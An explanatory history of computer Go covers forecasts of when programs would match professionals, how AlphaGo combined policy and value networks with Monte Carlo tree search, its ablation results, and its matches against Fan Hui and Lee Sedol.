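Hsu had to limit both the number of moves searched at each turn and the computation needed to score positions. He planned to limit the moves by pruning. Alpha–beta pruning cuts the effective number of choices per turn to roughly its square root. Null-move pruning lets the opponent move twice in a row and abandons the line if a shallow search still finds the position good for the player who passed. Hsu estimated that the two together cut the number of choices to its fourth root, which is under four for Go's 200 moves. Deep Blue, using alpha–beta alone, had faced about six. A 12-turn search in Go would then need to examine no more positions than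 Deep Blue's search had.

To score each of those positions, the program would still have to work out which groups were alive. Hsu thought this might take a further search of between a thousand and a million positions each time, provided that the program saved its conclusions about local fights and reused them elsewhere in the tree. He expected faster hardware to handle the extra computation. A modern chip could be 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue, using 480 such chips would multiply the speed by another 100, and ten years of progress in chip-making would multiply it by 100 again, making the system a million times as fast as Deep Blue.

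AlphaGo arrived within the ten years Hsu forecast but did not use his method. The weak step in that method was probably the scoring. Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?* objected that deciding which stones are alive is about as hard as the original problem, and that Hsu underestimated how much local fights affect one another. It also named Monte Carlo methods as the most promising direction, which was closer to AlphaGo's method than what Hsu's article proposed.

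MoGo's win over Kim in August 2008 led to two very different forecasts. David Doshay, who had suggested the match, told the American Go E-Journal that programs had improved by nine stones in a year and that he suspected the next nine "will fall quickly now". Bob Hearn, a researcher at Dartmouth College, calculated that it would take 32 years.

Hearn started from a remark by one of MoGo's programmers that doubling the computation let the program win 63% of games against its previous version. He took that as half a stone of strength, so one stone required four times the computation. With computing power doubling about every two years, each stone would take four years. Kim had estimated that a game with eight stones would be hard. Eight stones at four years each came to 32 years, which gave 2040.

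Hearn said that the figure seemed surprisingly long and that ten years felt more reasonable. He considered it optimistic to assume that the 63% gain would continue indefinitely and would hold against opponents other than an older copy of the program. He considered it pessimistic to assume no improvement in the Monte Carlo method, but guessed that better algorithms would save only about a decade. A doubling time of 18 months instead of two years gives 24 years.

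The later games show that Hearn's forecast was wrong mainly because of its assumption about algorithms. Between August 2008 and March 2012, the handicap in the best wins fell from nine stones to four. At Hearn's rate, gaining those five stones should have taken about a thousand times the computation (4⁵ = 1,024) and 20 years. It took less than four years, and Zen beat Takemiya on four PCs with a total of 22 cores, a much smaller system than MoGo's. Even allowing for different opponents and the luck of single games, most of the gain must have come from software. Hearn's date was wrong by more than 20 years, but he had identified the reason in advance.

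In early 2009 Hearn asked the computer Go mailing list how long it would be until a program beat any professional in an even game, and how long until one could routinely beat the best. AlphaGo beat its first professional in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, only five months later.

### Forecasts from experience, and straight lines

By 2014 Go programmers had seen progress slow. When Wired asked Coulom when a machine would win without a handicap, he answered "maybe ten years". His program Crazy Stone had just beaten Yoda with a four-stone handicap, the same as it had received against Ishida a year before, so his guess was reasonable for programs of its type. AlphaGo won without a handicap eight years sooner than he guessed.

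In *Go-bot*, the print version of the IEEE Spectrum article, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) also wrote that progress had slowed over the past few years. They expected programs to match the best humans eventually but gave no date. Schaeffer said this could plausibly happen soon, though ten years earlier he had not expected it in his lifetime. They proposed to keep refining MCTS with "a dash of knowledge", such as small patterns of stones, and suggested that programs might not need to evaluate positions at all. They were right that MCTS would be part of the answer, but they did not foresee how much of the improvement would come from learned evaluation.

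An alternative to these opinions was to draw a straight line through the handicaps and find when it reached zero. The table does this with hindsight, using dates from Wedd's list. The results are calculations for comparison, not published forecasts.

| Wins used | Stones gained per year | Line reaches an even game |
|---|---|---|
| 17 stones in November 1991, 11 in November 1997 | 1.0 | late 2008 |
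| 9 in August 2008, 6 in February 2009 | 5.9 | early 2010 |
| 9 in August 2008, 6 in November 2010 | 1.3 | mid-2015 |
| 9 in August 2008, 4 in March 2012 | 1.4 | early 2015 |
| 9 in August 2008, 3 in March 2016 | 0.8 | early 2020 |

The top row comes from the Ing Prize, in which the winner of an annual computer tournament played young humans of about amateur 6 dan strength. Its sponsor offered 40 million Taiwanese dollars, over a million US dollars, for a win without a handicap. Programs won with 17 handicap stones in 1991 and with 11 in 1997, but lost every game with nine stones in the next three years, so a forecast based on a line through the two wins would soon have failed.

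The other rows show how much the forecast depends on the choice of games. Both six-stone wins are in the survey, but one gives a forecast of 2010 and the other 2015. With whole years instead of exact dates, nine stones in 2008 and six in 2010 give 2014. The line that reaches mid-2015 comes within a few months of AlphaGo's first win over a professional, but only by coincidence. The programs whose results produced that line still needed three or four stones then, and the line through all their results up to March 2016 points to 2020.

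### Where "a decade away" came from

DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo, published in Nature in January 2016, described the program's victory over a professional as a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away. Silver and Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo*, a blog post announcing the result, that experts had predicted it would take at least another ten years. AFP also reported this prediction before AlphaGo's match with Lee.

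For this remark, the Nature paper cites Schaeffer's 2000 survey of game-playing programs, Müller's 2002 review of computer Go, and the 2014 Wired article. It does not cite the 2012 survey, which gave no date, although Silver was an author of both. The 2000 and 2002 works predate MCTS, so only the Wired article can show what experts thought of the programs of 2015. Coulom's estimate there, "maybe ten years", is less definite than "at least a decade".

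At least one person expected a much earlier date. In *Go and AI*, a forum thread begun in 2015, Charles Matthews reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, expected Go to be solved by about 2016. Matthews said that the wording was his own and that "solved" meant the level Deep Blue had reached in chess. The report is second-hand, and Hassabis knew his company's research from the inside, but the date was right. Another contributor to the thread suggested that a neural network trained on human games could propose moves for MCTS to search. The contributor thought such a program might reach professional level, but called this "a bit of a leap of faith".

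## How AlphaGo won in 2015 and 2016

### Networks that predicted expert moves

In December 2014 two research groups published convolutional neural networks that predicted expert moves much better than the pattern counts MoGo had used. Such a network passes the board through a stack of layers, each applying small filters at every point. Early layers pick out local shapes, later ones combine them over larger areas, and the last gives a probability for every possible move. Training adjusts the network on millions of positions from strong players' games to raise the probability of the move the player chose.

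In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, Clark and Storkey (2014) trained a network that correctly predicted 41.1% of expert moves in one collection of games and 44.4% in another. The best earlier method they knew of had reached 41%. They left previous moves out of the network's input because a network can score well by guessing that the next stone will land near the last one, without learning much about Go. Without any search, their network consistently beat GNU Go, a well-known program that did not use MCTS. They suggested that a search could use such predictions to discard most moves and explore only the promising ones.

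In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) trained a 12-layer network that predicted 55% of moves correctly. Silver was one of the paper's four authors. Another, the 6 dan amateur Aja Huang, predicted about 52% of the moves in a sample of the same positions. A small three-layer network won 3% of its games against GNU Go, while the 12-layer network won 97%. Without search, it also won 46% of its games against MoGo, which used 100,000 roll-outs per move. It won only 11% against Pachi, a stronger MCTS program.

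The network was slow, which made it hard to combine with a search. It took 0.15 seconds to process a batch of 128 positions, and the search could play about 7,000 roll-outs in that time. Maddison and colleagues therefore let the search continue without waiting for the network and added the network's probabilities when they were ready. The combined program, which still used RAVE, beat the network alone in 87% of games. But the network rated only moves, so the program still needed roll-outs to estimate who was ahead.

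### How DeepMind trained AlphaGo

AlphaGo added a second network for that purpose. DeepMind first trained the policy network, which had 13 layers, on about 30 million positions from 160,000 games by KGS players ranked 6 to 9 dan (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*).

The most accurate version of the policy network predicted 57.0% of the human moves. It averaged its output over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, which took 55 milliseconds per position. The version DeepMind used in matches took about 5 milliseconds and predicted 55.4%. Without search, the slower network won 69% of games against the faster one, but inside AlphaGo's search it won only 5%. AlphaGo's policy network was therefore hardly more accurate than the network of 2014, so most of the improvement since then must have come from other parts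 of the program.

DeepMind next improved a copy of the policy network by having it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Training against only the latest version could have taught it tricks that worked against no one else. After each game, training made all the copy's moves slightly more probable if it had won and slightly less probable if it had lost. This sometimes rewards a bad move or punishes a good one, but over many games good moves occur more often in wins. After a day and about 1.3 million games, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, without using any search itself.

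DeepMind trained the value network last, to estimate from a position who would win if the improved policy network played both sides. Its first attempt, using complete human games, failed. Each game supplied about 180 positions, which all shared the same result and differed from one to the next by a single stone. The network could therefore reduce its error by memorising which game a position came from and who had won it. Its mean squared error, the average squared gap between prediction and result, was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones.

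DeepMind fixed this by using only one position per game. The human games would have provided only 160,000 positions, far too few, so it generated 30 million new games. In each, the original policy network played up to a random point, the program made one random legal move to make the positions more varied, and the improved network played the rest. For training, DeepMind kept only the position after the random move and the game's final result. The error was now 0.226 in training and 0.234 on new positions, so what the network had learned carried over to games it had not seen.

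One evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as averaging roll-outs played by the improved policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation.

### What AlphaGo kept and replaced

AlphaGo still used MCTS. At each position s in the tree, it selected the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c·P(s,a)·√N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average result of the simulations through that move, where −1 is a loss and +1 is a win for the player to move. P(s,a) is the policy network's probability for the move. N(s,a) and N(s) count visits, as in UCT, and DeepMind set the constant c to 5.

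Unlike UCT, AlphaGo could leave an unlikely move untried for a long time. With c = 5, an untried move that the policy network rates at 2% has a bonus of 1 after 100 visits to the position. A move rated at 0.1% gets the same bonus only after 40,000 visits to the position. Leaving such moves untried saves a lot of time but risks overlooking a strong move that human experts rarely play.

When a simulation reached the edge of the tree, AlphaGo judged the position there in two ways and combined the results:

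V = (1 − λ)·v + λ·z

Here v is the value network's estimate, and z is the result of one roll-out, either +1 or −1. DeepMind set λ to 0.5, which gave v and z equal weight. If the value network gave 0.4 (a 70% chance of winning) and the roll-out ended in a loss, the position scored 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.3. The program then averaged this score into the value of each move that led to the position. When its time ran out, it played the most visited move.

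The table sets these parts beside those in *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*.

| Part | 2012 article | AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | MCTS, averaging results | Kept |
| Early knowledge about moves | Expert patterns, entered as virtual games | Policy network |
| Exploration bonus | UCT formula; none in MoGo with RAVE | Proportional to the policy network's probability |
| Judging a new position | Roll-out | Roll-out and value network, averaged |
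| Roll-out rule | Handmade or learned patterns | Learned weights on small patterns |
| Sharing results between positions | RAVE | Dropped |

Silver and colleagues wrote in their Methods section that AlphaGo used neither all-moves-as-first nor RAVE, because these biased estimates did not seem to add any benefit once the policy network supplied prior knowledge. The policy network could identify promising moves in a single evaluation of the position, before any simulations. Without RAVE, AlphaGo used an exploration bonus again, which fits the 2012 article's explanation of why MoGo did best without one.

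AlphaGo also used expert knowledge differently. MoGo treated the probability that an expert would choose a move as a win rate and added it to the move's record as virtual games. AlphaGo used this probability in the bonus instead, so the win record came from the simulations. AlphaGo's method is closer to the article's alternative, which adds the pattern estimate directly to a move's score.

AlphaGo's search worked better with the policy network that imitated humans than with the stronger network improved by self-play. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because humans choose a varied set of promising moves, while self-play concentrates on a single best one. MoGo's programmers had seen something similar in their roll-outs, where the strongest rule was not the most useful.

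Two smaller changes dealt with speed. AlphaGo normally added a position to its tree only after about 40 visits, instead of adding one in every simulation, because the networks would otherwise have been too slow. While one processor was following a line of play, the program temporarily recorded three losses there to steer other processors elsewhere. This reduced the duplicated work that the 2012 article had described as a weakness of parallel search.

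Silver was the only one of the 2012 article's seven authors who also co-wrote the AlphaGo paper. He and Huang were joint first authors, and he worked on the search, the networks and the system for testing them. The paper cites the 2012 article on the dominance of MCTS in Go and the use of MCTS in other fields.

### Tests against other programs

DeepMind ran a tournament with five seconds per move. AlphaGo on a single machine won 494 of 495 games against Crazy Stone, Zen, Pachi, Fuego and GNU Go. It also won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi when it gave them four handicap stones. White kept the usual komi in these games, so the handicap was worth about half a move less than an ordinary one. Even so, these results alone suggested that AlphaGo was near professional strength, because 9 dan professionals had sometimes lost to Crazy Stone and Zen when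 giving them four stones. However, a lead over other programs need not carry over to humans.

Silver and colleagues also removed parts of AlphaGo and measured how well it played without them. The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games and corresponds to roughly one amateur rank. Crazy Stone, the strongest rival program, was rated 1929.

| Version of AlphaGo | Rating | Wins against Crazy Stone |
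|---|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and roll-outs (λ = 0.5) | 2890 | 100% |
| Policy network and roll-outs (λ = 1) | 2416 | 98% |
| Policy network and value network (λ = 0) | 2177 | 74% |
| Value network and roll-outs | 2077 | 80% |
| Value network only | 1655 | 36% |
| Policy network only, without search | 1517 | 8% |
| Roll-outs only | 1457 | 5% |

The versions that searched without the policy network used a simpler pattern rule to suggest moves.

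With the policy network in place, the version that used only roll-outs won 61% of its games against the version that used only the value network, so the value network had not made roll-outs obsolete. The version that combined both won at least 95% of its games against every other version, which suggests that the two methods made different mistakes.

Without its value network, AlphaGo still had a policy network and old-fashioned roll-outs, which were enough to beat every earlier program but probably not a professional. This version was rated 2416, while Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo played in October 2015, was rated 2908 on the same scale. Based on those ratings, it would be expected to win only about one game in 18 against him, though DeepMind did not play such a match.

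The tests only partly separate the effect of AlphaGo's method from that of its computing power. The single-machine AlphaGo used 48 ordinary processors (CPUs) and eight graphics processors (GPUs), which run neural networks quickly. Crazy Stone had 32 CPUs, Pachi 16 and Zen eight, which was the best set-up each program supported. More CPUs cannot explain AlphaGo's lead, because the version without either neural network had all 48 and still lost 95% of its games to Crazy Stone. AlphaGo did not need a huge number of GPUs either, since it still had a rating of 2181 with one GPU and two seconds per move.

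The version for matches ran on many machines, with a total of 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. It won 77% of its games against the single-machine version and had a rating of 3140. Using more than 20 times the hardware raised the rating by 250 points, while adding both networks to the version that used only roll-outs had raised it by more than 1,400.

Training also took computing power, however, and the tests did not vary how much was used. DeepMind trained the networks on 50 GPUs, for about three weeks on human moves, a day on self-play and a week on the value network, and also generated the 30 million games. The older programs had nothing comparable. The experiments show that the networks added far more strength than extra processors during play, but not how good the networks would have been with a tenth of the training. They also show that the value network played better when it learned from games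 by the improved policy network instead of the original one, but not by how much.

### Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

Fan, a 2 dan professional, had won the European championship three years in a row. He played AlphaGo at DeepMind's London office from 5 to 9 October 2015, in even games on the full board, and lost the formal match 5–0. He lost the first game by 2.5 points and resigned the other four.

On the same days, AlphaGo and Fan also played five informal games, which AlphaGo won 3–2. Each side had an hour plus three 30-second periods in the formal games, but only the three periods in the informal ones. Fan had chosen the conditions, and both sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match. The full record of 8–2 still shows a clear advantage for AlphaGo, but makes it look less dominant than the 5–0 that DeepMind announced in January 2016.

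Lee Sedol saw the games and thought he could still beat the program after giving it a handicap of a stone or two. Jonathan Schaeffer, who had written in 2014 about the prospects for computer Go, said that this was not yet a Deep Blue moment and expected Lee to win. Lee was a 9 dan professional with 18 international titles, and Silver and Hassabis called him the top player of the past decade.

The match took place in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016, with two hours per side plus overtime. AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game, a stone placed diagonally above one of Lee's, surprised professional commentators, who said few humans would have considered it.

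Lee won the fourth game with White. AlphaGo had built a large area of influence in the centre, and by move 76 commentators thought Lee was losing. At move 78 he wedged a stone between Black's stones there. AlphaGo answered badly, while still estimating its chance of winning at about 70%. Its estimate fell sharply only at move 87, and it then played a series of poor moves that let Lee take the lead. It resigned after move 180. The commentator David Ormerod suspected a known weakness of MCTS, in which the search spends so little time on an unlikely-looking move that it misses the one continuation that matters. This is plausible because the selection rule can leave a move almost untried if the policy network gives it a very low probability. But the game record alone can't show whether the policy network, the value network or the roll-outs caused the mistake.

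AlphaGo had improved since October, but it is unclear how much hardware contributed. According to one account, it used about as much computing power as it had against Fan; according to another, it used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. In DeepMind's earlier tests, a system with that many CPUs and GPUs rated only 28 points above the one that played Fan. But Google also used its own specialised chips in Seoul, which those tests did not include.

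AlphaGo's win over Lee met the standard in "The Grand Challenge of Computer Go", a triumph comparable to Deep Blue's over Kasparov, but its earlier win over Fan did not. Lee had won a major Korean title a few weeks before the match, so he was a "top professional" by the article's own definition, and AlphaGo's 4–1 was a wider margin than Deep Blue's 3½–2½. However, Lee was not the top-ranked player at the time, and a player of equal strength would win at least four games out of five about 19% of the time. Both reservations became much weaker in 2017, when a later version of AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie 3–0.

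### After the matches

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games and played without roll-outs. Removing roll-outs from the 2016 program had lowered its rating by about 700 points, but better training of the network made them unnecessary. Tree search was therefore the main part of the 2012 methods that remained.

Very strong Go programs still have weaknesses that ordinary play rarely exposes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents that won more than 97% of their games against the later program KataGo. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences and found that none withstood newly trained opponents.

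In normal play between humans and Go programs, the human now gets the handicap stones. Shin Jin-seo, South Korea's top player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap, according to technews (2026), *シン・ジンソがKataGoに勝った夜、人間の囲碁はまだ終わっていないのか*.
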